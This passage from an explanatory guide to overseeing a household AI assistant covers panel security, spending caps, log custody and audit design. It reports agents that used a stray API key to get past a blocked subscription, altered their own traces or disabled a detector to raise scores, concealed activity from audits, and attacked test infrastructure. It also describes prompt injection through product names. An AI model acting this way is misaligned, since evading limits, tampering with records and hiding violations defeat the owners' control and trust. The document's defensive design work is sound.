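OpenClaw's control panel accepts only local connections by default, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* nevertheless counted 21,639 instances reachable from the internet on 31 January 2026. Most of them still required an access token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that some users' panels also leaked keys to other services.

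An assistant that can write code might build its own panel and put it online. *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that some of those apps, built with the AI system Grok, exposed patient records and employees' credentials.

A page meant only for viewing can also let viewers take control. Before a fix in February 2026, OpenClaw had an observer window that showed the agent's browser without requiring a password. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32064* (2026) records that anyone who could connect to the window could also operate the browser. The household should put viewing and control on separate pages, with a login for each parent, and make both reachable only from the home network or through an encrypted tunnel.

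The panel displays text that outsiders wrote, such as product names from the grocery shop, and a good login does not make that text safe. If a product name contains a small program and the panel inserts it into the page unchanged, the mother's browser may run it with her permissions and raise the €50 limit. The panel must convert such text so that the browser displays it but never runs it.

Some panels add a language model that answers questions about the logs, as in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026). A product name in the logs could then contain an instruction telling the model to leave an order out of its summary. Anthropic screens tool outputs for such instructions and warns the model before it reads them. In an outside evaluation commissioned by the company, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models with these protections on. This is encouraging, but the attacks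 targeted agents doing tasks, not models summarising logs. Ordinary code should calculate the panel's totals and alerts, and the summarising model should have no tools.

Finally, the assistant may be able to edit the panel, as Ouroboros can edit the user interface that Razzhigaev and colleagues gave it. Tidying the page could then remove the row showing refusals without reasons, while the record and its fingerprints stayed correct. Like the recorder, the panel therefore needs its own user account and code that the assistant can't change. It should be able to read the record but not write to it. The assistant can still propose a new layout for a parent to approve. As a further check, the panel's entry count should match the count in the latest message to the grandmother.

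## Metering and capping the system's spending

The gateway can block a paid call if it has permission to do so and can calculate what the call could cost before sending it. The web panel can only show what the assistant has already spent.

### What one model call costs

Model providers set their prices per million tokens, with different prices for different kinds. Input tokens are the text the harness sends. Cached input tokens are the part of that text that the provider has kept from a recent call and can reuse cheaply, such as the standing instructions. Output tokens are the reply. Reasoning tokens are the model's intermediate steps, which providers normally charge at the output price even if the customer never sees them. The cost of a call is

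C = (n_in × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out + n_reason × p_out) / 1,000,000 + T

Each n is a number of tokens, each p is a price per million tokens, and T is the charge for tools such as web search. OpenAI describes the same calculation for the token part, multiplying the number of tokens in each category by its rate and adding the results.

Suppose the mother asks which nearby shop has oat milk on offer. The table uses the November 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* for gpt-6.1-sol, a mid-priced model. The token counts are invented.

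| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, including search results | 3,000 tokens | $2.00 per million | $0.0060 |
| Cached input | 9,000 tokens | $0.10 per million | $0.0009 |
| Spoken answer | 200 tokens | $10.00 per million | $0.0020 |
| Reasoning | 600 tokens | $10.00 per million | $0.0060 |
| Web search | 1 search | $10.00 per thousand | $0.0100 |
| Total | | | $0.0249 |

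The same question would cost more if the 9,000 tokens weren't in the cache yet. OpenAI would charge $2.50 per million to store them for 30 minutes, bringing the total to $0.0465.

Without the search, the call costs $0.0149. The household's 300 daily exchanges need about 600 calls a day, which would cost $268 over a 30-day month. The same calls would cost $14 on gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, and $1,422 on gpt-6-astra. An edit that changes one model name could multiply the bill by about 100. Suppose the family uses the cheapest model for most requests and sets a cap of $20 a month.

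Some services charge by time. OpenAI estimates the cost of live transcription at $0.017 a minute, so 300 four-second clips a day would cost about $0.34. If the assistant edited its speech code and left the connection open all day, transcribing one microphone would cost $24.48 a day, more than the family's cap for the whole month.

### Estimated, metered and billed cost

The household has three different figures for the cost of the oat milk question.

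| Figure | When it is available | What it is based on | Oat milk question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | Before the call | Expected input and the longest reply allowed | At most $0.08 |
| Metered cost | Seconds after the call | Token counts in the provider's response | $0.0249 |
| Billed cost | Up to a month later | The provider's invoice | Part of a monthly total |

The estimate assumes 12,000 input tokens at the $2.50 storage price, the full 4,000 output and reasoning tokens allowed, and one search. It is more than three times the metered cost because most replies stop well before the token limit. The cap should use the estimate because it is the only figure available before the call, and the panel should show the metered cost.

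Metering is easy to get wrong. A sample response in Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 105 input tokens, 6,039 output tokens, 7,123 tokens read from the cache, 7,345 written to it and one web search. At the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, that call would cost about $0.090. A meter that read only the fields named "input" and "output" would leave out the cache tokens and the web search, which make up a third of that cost.

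The meter also needs the right prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces that a million input tokens now cost $8, down from $10 for the previous version, and a million output tokens cost $40, down from $50. A meter still using the old prices would overstate both charges by 25%. Each cost entry should therefore record the prices used and the name of the model that answered, which may be a fallback model.

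The bill can differ from both other figures. OpenAI adds 10% when customers ask it to process data in a particular region, and a meter might not include that charge. Providers' meters can also be wrong. Under30CEO's *AI Pricing Shock* reports that users of an agent called Grok Bot saw a usage meter jump towards 100% in November 2026 with no matching activity. This evidence is secondhand. A family with its own metered total could dispute such a figure, and the call-by-call comparison with the provider's list, described earlier, would show where the two totals differ.

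### Which task spent the money

Each paid call needs the identifier of the job that caused it, because the parents can't work out what to change from a monthly total of $19.30. The gateway creates the identifier when a job starts and attaches it to every later call in that job, including retries and calls made by other agents. A job is a person's request, a background task such as the nightly summary, or a self-modification cycle. The gateway should put any call without an identifier under "unassigned". If that category grows, some code is probably making paid calls outside the normal route.

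A self-modification cycle includes much more than writing the new code. This invented example uses the 60 tests from the panel.

| Step | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and choosing a change | 6 | $0.31 |
| Writing the change | 9 | $0.44 |
| Three model reviewers | 3 | $0.36 |
| Running 60 tests | 120 | $1.79 |
| Total | 138 | $2.90 |

The cost of any earlier draft that reviewers rejected counts toward the same cycle. The family can then compare the cycle's cost with its benefit. An edit that cost $2.90 and saves a tenth of a cent per call would pay for itself after 2,900 calls, or about five days.

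When several calls share a cost, the system needs a rule for assigning it. If ten calls use the same 9,000 cached tokens, the provider charges $0.0225 to store them on the first call and $0.0009 to read them on each of the others. The simplest rule is to assign each call what the provider charged for it, but this makes the first request of the morning look wasteful. Splitting the cost evenly gives $0.0031 per call. Either rule works as long as the panel shows which one is used and the assistant can't change it.

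### How bills run away

Several people have published detailed accounts of bills their agents ran up. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a coding agent that kept reviewing the same data while its owner was travelling. OpenAI charged Albergotti $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day, for a total of just under $500. The account had no limit on automatic top-ups.

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of a software company, told Fortune (2026) about an agent that spent $1,000 in a weekend. According to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, the account refilled automatically in steps of $1,000, without approval. A prepaid balance normally stops spending when it runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that limit.

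In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes an agent that was analysing images and videos on a subscription plan, with instructions to continue until it had finished. When it used up the plan's allowance, it wrote programs that called OpenAI's paid API directly, using a key from a settings file in its working folder. The programs made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost about $453. None of these calls appeared in the agent's log because separate programs had made them. The developer had set a $600 limit and alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill was $812.47.

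The developer doesn't consider this a malfunction, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent meant to cause harm. Its route to its goal was blocked, and it had a working key. The household's assistant would have no such key, because only the gateway holds them.

A spending cap has to cover every service the assistant can pay for, including rented computers. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case that a cap on model calls wouldn't have prevented. An agent with full access to an Amazon cloud account had the task of scanning a hobbyist computer network. It rented five large machines and then repeated the setup several times. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

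*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the fastest case, citing a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent encountered an empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle and kept trying to correct it. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000, or nearly $14 a second. The account is secondhand, but the mechanism is the same as in Albergotti's case.

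The fault may also lie in the harness, the program around the model. In another forum post, *GPT-5.6*, a user reports 25,000 calls in one session without any result and suspects that the harness was restarting in a loop.

### Eight calls that all pass the check

The obvious way to enforce a cap is to compare the amount spent with the limit before each call. Suppose the household has spent $19.90 of its $20 limit when the assistant asks eight model reviewers to read a code change it has written, all at the same time. Each call could cost up to $0.50.

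The gateway sends the first call because the total, $19.90, is below the $20 cap. The provider reports a call's cost only when the reply is complete, so the total is still $19.90 when the gateway checks the other seven calls, and it sends them too. If each call costs the full $0.50, the eight reviews cost $4.00 and bring the total to $23.90, which is $3.90 over the family's cap.

Adding the possible cost of the new call to the check would help here, because $19.90 plus $0.50 is more than $20. But simultaneous calls could still exceed the cap. If the household had spent $19.50, the check would calculate a possible total of exactly $20.00 for each of the eight calls and allow them all, and the bill could reach $23.50.

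### Reserving the maximum first

The solution is to set money aside before each call, as a hotel does when it blocks a deposit on a guest's card. For every paid call, the gateway does the following:

1. It calculates the most the call could cost.
2. It adds this maximum to the amount already spent and the amount reserved for other calls. If the sum is more than $20, it refuses the call or makes it wait. Otherwise it reserves the maximum.
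3. It saves the reservation to disk and sends the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it adds the metered cost to the amount spent and releases the reservation.
5. If no reply arrives, it keeps the reservation until the provider's records show what the call cost.

The second step must be indivisible, meaning no other call can read or change the totals between the check and the reservation. Databases provide this as a standard feature. With $19.90 already spent, none of the eight reviews could start. The next table shows what would happen to three of them if the household had spent $18.90.

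| Event | Spent | Reserved | Left under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $18.90 | $0.00 | $1.10 |
| Review 1 reserves $0.50 | $18.90 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Review 2 reserves $0.50 | $18.90 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Review 3 needs $0.50 and waits | $18.90 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Review 1 ends and costs $0.12 | $19.02 | $0.50 | $0.48 |
| Review 2 ends and costs $0.15 | $19.17 | $0.00 | $0.83 |
| Review 3 reserves $0.50 | $19.17 | $0.50 | $0.33 |

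The amount spent plus the amount reserved never exceeds $20, so the household can't go over its cap however many calls run at once. Reserving money this way causes some delay. Review 3 had to wait even though all three reviews would probably have fitted under the cap.

The guarantee also holds only if the maximum cost set for each call is correct. For gpt-6.1-sol, 40,000 input tokens at the $2.50 storage price cost $0.10, and 40,000 output and reasoning tokens cost $0.40, so the $0.50 maximum is correct only if the gateway enforces both token limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 922,000 input and 128,000 output tokens, so without limits at the gateway, a single call could cost $15.62 at the ordinary prices, or more than three quarters of the family's monthly cap.

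Tools can add tokens beyond the gateway's estimate. Anthropic estimates that an average web page adds about 2,500 input tokens and a research paper about 125,000. At $2 per million tokens, the paper would cost $0.25. Anthropic lets developers limit the length of fetched pages, and the gateway should set that limit and a maximum number of searches for each call.

### Alerts, slowing and stopping

A hard stop isn't the only way to control spending.

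| Method | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing, unless somebody acts | The parent may be asleep, or the figure may be late |
| Slowing | Spending per hour | A loop can continue for days |
| Hard stop | Total spending | It can interrupt a useful task |

Alerts that depend on billing data can arrive too late. InfoQ reports that Amazon's budget alerts use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. In one case, attackers stole access keys from a small agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month, and their use of Claude models cost it $14,000 in a day. Calls appear in Amazon's activity log within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on the calls themselves. The household's gateway can alert a parent immediately, but only about calls that go through it. Someone with a stolen key would bypass the gateway, so the family should also set whatever limits the provider offers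 and restrict the key to the models the family uses.

Slowing the spending gives people time to react. If the accounting agent had been limited to 60 calls an hour, an hour of the loop would have cost about $200 at the same price per call, but the loss would still have grown until somebody noticed. Switching to a cheaper model is another way to slow spending, as long as the gateway logs the switch.

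A hard stop limits the loss even if nobody is watching, but it can do harm if it interrupts a task. The assistant might unlock the front door for a courier and reach the cap before locking it again. It might also buy the outward train tickets for a family trip, then be unable to pay for the model call that would book the return.

The gateway can avoid most of these cases by reserving enough money for the whole task before the first step that has outside effects. It can also keep $1 of the $20 for finishing tasks already under way. Safety shouldn't depend on a paid call, so ordinary code should lock the door after five minutes, even if no money is left. An interrupted code change is easier to handle, because the launcher can keep running the old version.

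For this household, I would set an alert for when a day's spending passes $2, about four times the normal amount, and a hard stop for when the month's spending reaches $20. The gateway should record each stopped call as a refusal, with the cap as the reason. Otherwise, someone reading the log might think a child who was told "I can't do that" had broken a rule.

### What two self-modifying systems spent

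Hope, the Ouroboros deployment, is a much larger system than the household's. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that it spent $110,600 on models over 161 days and processed 79.7 billion tokens. This gives

- $110,600 / 161 ≈ $687 a day
- $110,600 / 79,700 million tokens ≈ $1.39 per million tokens

A month at that rate would cost about $20,600, roughly a thousand times the family's cap. Dividing the total by Hope's 1,085 self-modification commits gives $102 per commit, but this isn't the cost of a code change, because the same money also paid for conversations with about 3,600 people. Job identifiers would separate the two kinds of spending, which the published total combines.

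The average price per token is more useful for comparing months within one system than for comparing systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Steinberger, the developer of OpenClaw, showed a month's bill of $1,305,088.81 for 603 billion tokens, or $2.16 per million. The spending was intentional, and his employer, OpenAI, paid for it. The agent that switched to the paid API cost about $7.28 per million. The difference may come from the models used, the share of cached input or the length of the replies, so it doesn't show which system wasted more.

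A 15-iteration run of the Self-Improving Coding Agent cost about $7,000, or about $467 per iteration. Robeyns and colleagues found that a bad idea was expensive because it led to a long editing step and then an even more expensive round of tests. The average cost per test problem fell from $1.91 for the starting version to $1.70 for the last. At that saving of $0.21, the run would pay for itself only after about 33,000 problems, although its main purpose was to improve the agent's scores.

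### Why the assistant shouldn't own the meter

The Self-Improving Coding Agent also shows how a cost figure can influence a system's development. Robeyns and colleagues chose the version that would make the next edit by its utility, a single number between 0 and 1:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score is the share of available marks earned, and cost and time are measured per problem. A version that costs nothing gets the full 0.25 for cost, and one that costs $10 or more gets none. If a problem takes more than 300 seconds, the harness cancels it and halves its utility.

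Robeyns and colleagues think that the short time limit, and to a lesser degree the cost limit, kept the starting agent from scoring as high as the model otherwise could have. Much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower costs.

If a version costs $2.20 per problem and an edit makes the meter report zero, the version's utility rises by 0.25 × 2.20/10 = 0.055. To gain as much without tampering with the meter, it would have to raise its score by 11 percentage points. Breaking the meter is probably much easier, and the selection process treats both gains the same. The earlier agent that removed its detector's markers got its perfect score in the same way, by disabling the measurement.

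Robeyns and colleagues don't describe any version that falsified its costs. But an edit can accidentally make the reported cost too low, for example by moving work into a separate program that the meter doesn't cover, or by counting only the last of three attempts. A system that keeps the versions with the lowest reported costs will tend to keep such edits.

The household's assistant comes under the same pressure as soon as the parents ask it to save money. The meter, the price list, the reservations and the cap should therefore be in the gateway, under an account that the assistant can't change. The gateway should take token counts directly from the provider's response. The assistant should be able to read its costs, because it needs them to find savings, and it can ask for a higher cap. Only a parent should be able to raise the cap, and the record should show who raised it, the new amount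 and when it expires.

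## Who may write, read and erase the record

The family can give the powers to write, read and erase the record to different parties. For example, a parent who reads the record every week doesn't need to be able to delete entries, and a guest who wants a recording deleted doesn't need access to the rest of the record.

### Seven powers and five parties

These powers include adding, reading and deleting entries. Somebody corrects an entry in an append-only record by adding a later one that points out the mistake. Hiding an entry blocks access to its payload or removes the entry from the panel, but leaves it in storage. Changing the retention period changes when the storage automatically deletes entries. Whoever holds the keys can sign new entries or decrypt the payloads of old ones.

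Surapani and colleagues order the parties to an agent's action by the source of its authority: the human user or data subject first, then the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. They want a person to be able to trace every consequential action and contest it afterwards. In this house the parents are both users and operators. A guest whom the microphone recorded by mistake is a data subject who never asked the assistant for anything, so the log needs a separate column for the person recorded.

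| Power | Assistant | Parents | Model provider | Outside auditor | Person recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Reports of its own activity | Approvals, waivers, comments | No | Findings | An objection, through a parent |
| Read | Its actions, results and costs | All entries, but other adults' words only after an incident | Only what calls to its model contain | Entries under investigation | Entries about them |
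| Correct | By a new entry | By a new entry | No | By a new entry | By a new entry, through a parent |
| Hide | One payload for 48 hours, with an alert | On the panel, with a visible marker | No | No | By request |
| Delete | By request | Only with the grandmother | No | No | By request |
| Change the retention period | No | Longer alone, shorter only with the grandmother | No | No | By request |
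| Hold the keys | Only to sign its own reports | To decrypt payloads | No | For single events | No |

The parents and the grandmother are joint custodians, which means they control deletion together. The auditor could be anyone whom both the family and the other side in a dispute accept.

Even the power to add entries needs limits. In Zhao's constructed example, an office agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The company's policy requires a permission from a separate authorization server, and that server's log contains none. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even though the agent's log contains a confirmation. The household's assistant may report that somebody said "yes" in the kitchen, but only the gateway should be able to write an approval, and only after a parent's phone has signed it.

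The panel should mark where it has hidden something, because an empty space is ambiguous. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing evidence that a policy withholds from evidence the system never captured. For a guest who looks up an entry about themselves, *When Agents Act Unwatched* would also have the panel show the claimed basis for the action, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

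The Agent Flight Recorder limits what an auditor can read by giving each event its own decryption key. It derives the keys in two steps, using a standard function called HKDF:

- K_t = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)
- k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event i)

In a dispute over the €66.80 grocery order, the parents could give an auditor the key for that one event. The auditor could decrypt the event and check its fingerprint, but couldn't use the key to derive any other event's key. The epoch key K_t, however, opens all the events in its epoch, normally 100, so a court that obtained it could read them all. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme therefore protects the other events only if the audit is cooperative.

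### Making the storage enforce the rules

Control AU-9 in the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert somebody when they detect any of these. Optional enhancements include write-once hardware, a copy on a physically separate system, cryptographic protection, read-only access, and the approval of two people before anyone moves or deletes a log. Another enhancement lets only some administrators manage the logs, because an administrator whose actions are under audit might alter the evidence. An AI assistant with administrator rights could also alter the logs of its own actions.

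AU-9 predates the current generation of AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, asks how to apply existing identity standards to these agents. Its questions include how agents can record what they do and what they intend so that nobody can alter the log and others can check it, how to trace an action back to the person who authorised it, how to issue and revoke agents' keys, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. NIST left these questions open and invited comments until 2 April 2026 for a planned demonstration project, which would focus on businesses.

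Taken literally, the question about logging would have the agent write its own log, which this household should avoid. Separate identities for agents and people, which the paper also discusses, are more useful here. If the assistant logged in to the storage with the father's account, the storage couldn't give them different permissions, and a deletion by either would appear under the father's name.

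With separate accounts, the family can start with a write-only credential, a login that lets the recorder add files to an outside copy but not read, change or delete them. In many storage services, saving a file under an existing name replaces the old file, so the storage must either reject repeated names or keep every version. An intruder who steals the credential could then add false entries but couldn't remove true ones.

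The program that makes the outside copy should also only add files. An ordinary synchronising program copies deletions too, so if somebody deleted Tuesday's file from the computer in the cupboard, the program would soon delete it from the outside copy.

Write-once storage locks files until a chosen date. Amazon's S3 storage service offers two kinds of lock. In "governance" mode, an administrator with a special permission can delete a locked file early. In "compliance" mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a locked file early or shorten the lock, although closing the account still removes the files.

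| Protection | Who can delete early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-only credential | Anyone with a stronger login | It limits only the recorder |
| Lock with an override | An administrator with special permission | Somebody may steal or misuse that login |
| Lock without an override | Nobody, short of closing the account | A private recording stays until the date |
| Two-person deletion | Two named people | They may agree to hide something |

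The household could use both kinds of lock. Event records contain fingerprints, times and tool names but no conversations, so a one-year lock without an override would do little harm. The payloads contain what people said, and a mistake there might need quick deletion. They could have a lock with an override that requires two people:

1. A parent selects the payload and gives a reason, and the recorder adds the request to the record.
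2. The grandmother receives the time, the type of event and the reason, and approves or refuses on her own phone.
3. A small program holds the override login and waits 24 hours, so that the other parent can object.
4. The program deletes the payload from every copy and adds an entry with both names and the reason.

The assistant must have no access to either approval or the override login. The two approvals must also come from different devices, because if the grandmother's account were open on the father's phone, he could delete a payload by himself.

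### Four reasons for letting the assistant erase entries

The best argument for letting the assistant erase parts of the record is speed. Suppose that at 3 a.m. it opens a web page that displays the password for the grocery shop, and the recorder saves the page. The assistant could remove the password from the record in a second. If it had to wait for the parents, who are asleep until seven, anyone who broke into the storage during those four hours could read the password.

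But deleting the log's copy doesn't make the password secret again, because the web page and the model provider may still have it. The proper remedy is to change the password, which makes the saved copy harmless. The gateway can also remove any password it already holds from a payload before the payload is stored. If a secret is hard to change, such as a bank account number, the assistant can block the payload for 48 hours and alert the parents, who can then ask the grandmother to approve deletion. The block must not be renewable, and either parent should be able to lift it. Blocking gives nearly all the benefit of fast deletion without the risk of destroying data by mistake.

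Correcting an error doesn't require deletion either. On the night of the jammed bolt, the record contained "front door locked" although the door was open. If the assistant replaced that entry with "bolt jammed", the record would no longer show what the assistant had told the family, and a parent who went to bed relying on the announcement would look careless. A later entry can give the true state and point to the original. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses this approach for later classifications of an event. Each classification is a separate signed record that identifies the event, the policy or rule of thumb applied, the reason, the time and the signer. The panel should show the correction beside the original, because a reader might otherwise see only the false entry.

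At this scale, saving space is a weak reason to let the assistant delete records. Events and audio clips together need about 14.4 GB a year, so a one-terabyte drive would hold nearly 70 years of them. Larger systems do need to discard data, but an automatic expiry rule can do that without the assistant deciding what to delete. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which concerns networks of many agents, recommends deleting raw data once its fingerprints are anchored. That saves the most space, but nobody can tell from the fingerprints alone what happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* says that retention rules must keep enough of the chain for people to verify what remains.

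An expiry rule can still give the assistant indirect control over what is erased. If the storage deletes the oldest entries whenever it fills up, the assistant can erase Tuesday's entries by writing enough new ones. At 512 bytes per event, 10 GB holds about 19.5 million events, and a faulty loop writing 1,000 a second would replace them all in under five and a half hours. Entries should therefore expire by age. The assistant also should not choose the category that determines how long an entry is kept. If "routine" entries last 30 days and "important" ones five years, the assistant could get the record of a purchase deleted years early by labelling it routine. The gateway can assign the category from the type of action, and any parent should be able to suspend expiry during a dispute.

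Privacy is the one reason that sometimes requires deletion. If a false wake records a guest talking about an illness, neither a correction nor a one-year wait is enough. The guest should be able to ask a parent to have the clip deleted, and the assistant can help by flagging recordings that contain no request. It shouldn't make the final decision, because a private clip can also be important evidence. For example, the guest might have mentioned the illness and then told the assistant to unlock the door.

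A less drastic measure is to store pseudonyms instead of names. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* escrows the table that links pseudonyms to identities, meaning another party holds it and releases it only under agreed conditions. Pseudonyms work less well for speech, since a voice or a remark may identify the speaker.

### Mistakes that erase their own evidence

Suppose the assistant has permission to remove duplicates. On Friday it finds two grocery orders for €66.80, placed two minutes apart, and deletes one, taking it for a repeated log entry. But the harness had retried the order after a timeout, and the shop had accepted both. When two deliveries arrive, the record contains one order, and the family concludes that the shop made a mistake.

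The assistant in this example made an honest mistake, but unlike other honest mistakes, the deletion also removed the evidence needed to discover it. If the assistant had kept the entry and added the note "probably a duplicate of the order at 17:24", the parents could have compared both entries with the shop's list and corrected the note.

If the assistant deleted 200 of its 2,000 daily entries and only one deletion in a thousand was wrong, it would still wrongly delete 73 entries a year. The family wouldn't know which ones, so it couldn't fully rely on a missing entry as evidence that something hadn't happened.

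The security company Asymmetric Security examined how OpenAI's agents collected data from 55 government and institutional websites. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, the agents had used private accounts and temporary email inboxes, and access logs were deleted or unreachable. The company couldn't establish whether the agents meant to conceal their activity or were working around the constraints of a test. Digi24's *Raport alarmant* adds that the temporary email accounts disappeared after 48 hours, and that without the missing evidence the investigators couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. The disappearance of the accounts may have been innocent, but it left the same gap in the evidence as deliberate erasure would have.

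Agents may also erase records if they have access to them. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of ten coding agents altered their own traces at least once when asked, and that all ten did so at least once when it raised their score. A family therefore can't rely on the model to refuse. Because the tests offered a direct instruction or incentive, they don't show how often an ordinary household assistant would alter its records.

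A record the assistant can't erase also protects people from false blame. If the father did say "unlock the door", a recording that nobody could have altered settles the matter for both the family and the company that made the speech recogniser. If the assistant could have edited the recording, either side could dismiss it as unreliable.

The four benefits of self-erasure therefore don't outweigh its drawbacks. The assistant can request a deletion, add a correction or briefly block a payload, while the custodian and the expiry rules handle the deletion itself.

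### What the assistant may read

The assistant needs to read some of the record, because it would have trouble fixing past failures it couldn't see. To repair its ordering tool, it needs the failed orders, the error codes, the code versions and the parents' corrections. It doesn't need to know which entries the parents have opened or will check next, or which requests were planted tests.

An assistant could use that information to behave well only where somebody is looking. *Blindfold* (2026) shows that if an agent can see which actions an audit will cover, the audit undercounts its violations. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), researchers audited some of a model's outputs during training, either at random or when a score crossed a threshold. With threshold audits, they found 3.7% more outputs just below the threshold than expected, compared with 0.1% more with random audits. They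 call this a first sign of avoidance, but the effect was small, and the overall audit rate rose during training, so the model wasn't escaping the audits on any large scale.

The parents can make the sample hard to predict by choosing it late. If the mother's phone picks 30 of Tuesday's entries at random on Wednesday morning, after the outside copy has received them, the assistant can't find out on Tuesday which ones will be in the sample. The rules themselves should not be secret, because an assistant that doesn't know orders over €50 need approval will break that rule by accident.

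Stating a rule may work better than threatening a check. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found in an experiment on programming tasks that a threat of review deterred cheating in one model, while a single sentence stating the rule deterred it in all of them. The agents' own accounts offered little protection, since only three in ten made the conflict clear and over 20% described code as compliant when it violated the specification. A stated rule is useful but doesn't replace a protected record, because a system can break its instructions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

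Letting the assistant read every conversation also creates a privacy risk. When it searches old entries, the harness sends their text to the language model on the provider's servers. The recorder should therefore give the assistant summaries and error codes by default, and full payloads only for a particular repair.

### When audits deter and when they teach concealment

If the parents checked more entries, an assistant that wanted to break a rule would have more reason to obey it, but also more reason to hide any violation. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this trade-off with an economic model.

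In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it chooses the violation, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider is the overseer. It commits in advance to a lottery over possible checks and writes the agent's training objective, including the size of any penalty. The agent knows the odds of the lottery but not its outcome, though in a later part of the paper it can make an effort to find out.

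Let g be the agent's gain from the violation compared with the authorised action, c the cost of concealment, p the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects the violation after concealment, and S the sanction. In simplified notation, the violation is worth

g − c − p × d × S

The agent violates if its expected net gain from doing so is positive for some level of concealment. In an invented example, the sanction is 40 points. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time, but the agent can spend 6 points on concealment to lower that to 10%.

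| Agent's choice | Value with 10% audits | Value with 30% audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 5, violates openly | 1.4 | −5.8 |
| Gain of 5, conceals | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Gain of 10, violates openly | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Gain of 10, conceals | 3.6 | 2.8 |

At a 10% audit rate, both agents violate openly, and each has a 9% chance of being caught. At 30%, the agent with the smaller gain obeys. The other still violates but now puts effort into concealing it, and its chance of being caught falls to 3%. Among 100 such pairs, violations fall from 200 to 100, while expected detections fall from 18 to 3. Counting only detected violations would therefore make the policy look much more effective than it was.

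Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some violations and that the remaining violators conceal at least as much as before. The chance of catching those violators can fall, as in the example, and the harm they do to others can rise, though neither always happens.

To deter an agent completely, the audit probability must reach a threshold. This is the largest value, over every level of concealment, of

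(g − c) / (d × S)

With concealment, the audit rate needed to deter the agent with a gain of 10 is (10 − 6) / (0.1 × 40) = 1, so every action would have to be audited. If the sanction were 4,000 points, auditing 1% of actions would be enough. With people, a severe penalty can't always replace frequent inspection, because offenders can't pay unlimited fines and employees want compensation for the risk of being harshly punished by mistake. A provider that writes an agent's training objective doesn't face these limits. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn the outcome of the lottery before acting, and sanctions can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

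If the agent can erase the evidence completely by giving up 6 points, d becomes zero and the threshold becomes infinite. The violation is then worth 4 points however often the overseer audits and however large the sanction is. The overseer must lower the gain, preserve the evidence better, or make the agent give up more points to conceal the violation.

Suppose instead that the agent can find out for 2 points whether an audit will follow, and violates only when none will. Its expected gain is then (1 − p) × 10 − 2, which stays positive until the audit probability p reaches 80%. The sanction doesn't affect this gain because the agent never violates when it would be caught. Rare audits with severe sanctions, which looked efficient, are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out when they will happen.

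Gans and Holden apply the model to the July 2026 incident, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents already had the answers to their tasks. They kept attacking to defeat an expected check on how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI's internal grader made no such check. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden instead attribute the failure to the size of the expected sanction and the timing of the draw. A disqualified agent could lose no more than the task's credit, and a grader fixed in advance was worth investigating.

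Most of the tasks the agents discussed had also never been solved by any OpenAI model. If an agent gets no reward for stopping, and the only downside of an unauthorised attempt is losing the reward if it is detected, the attempt is never worse than stopping. Giving credit for stopping reduces this incentive. Likewise, the panel should not count it as a failure when the household's assistant reports that it can't complete an order within the €50 limit.

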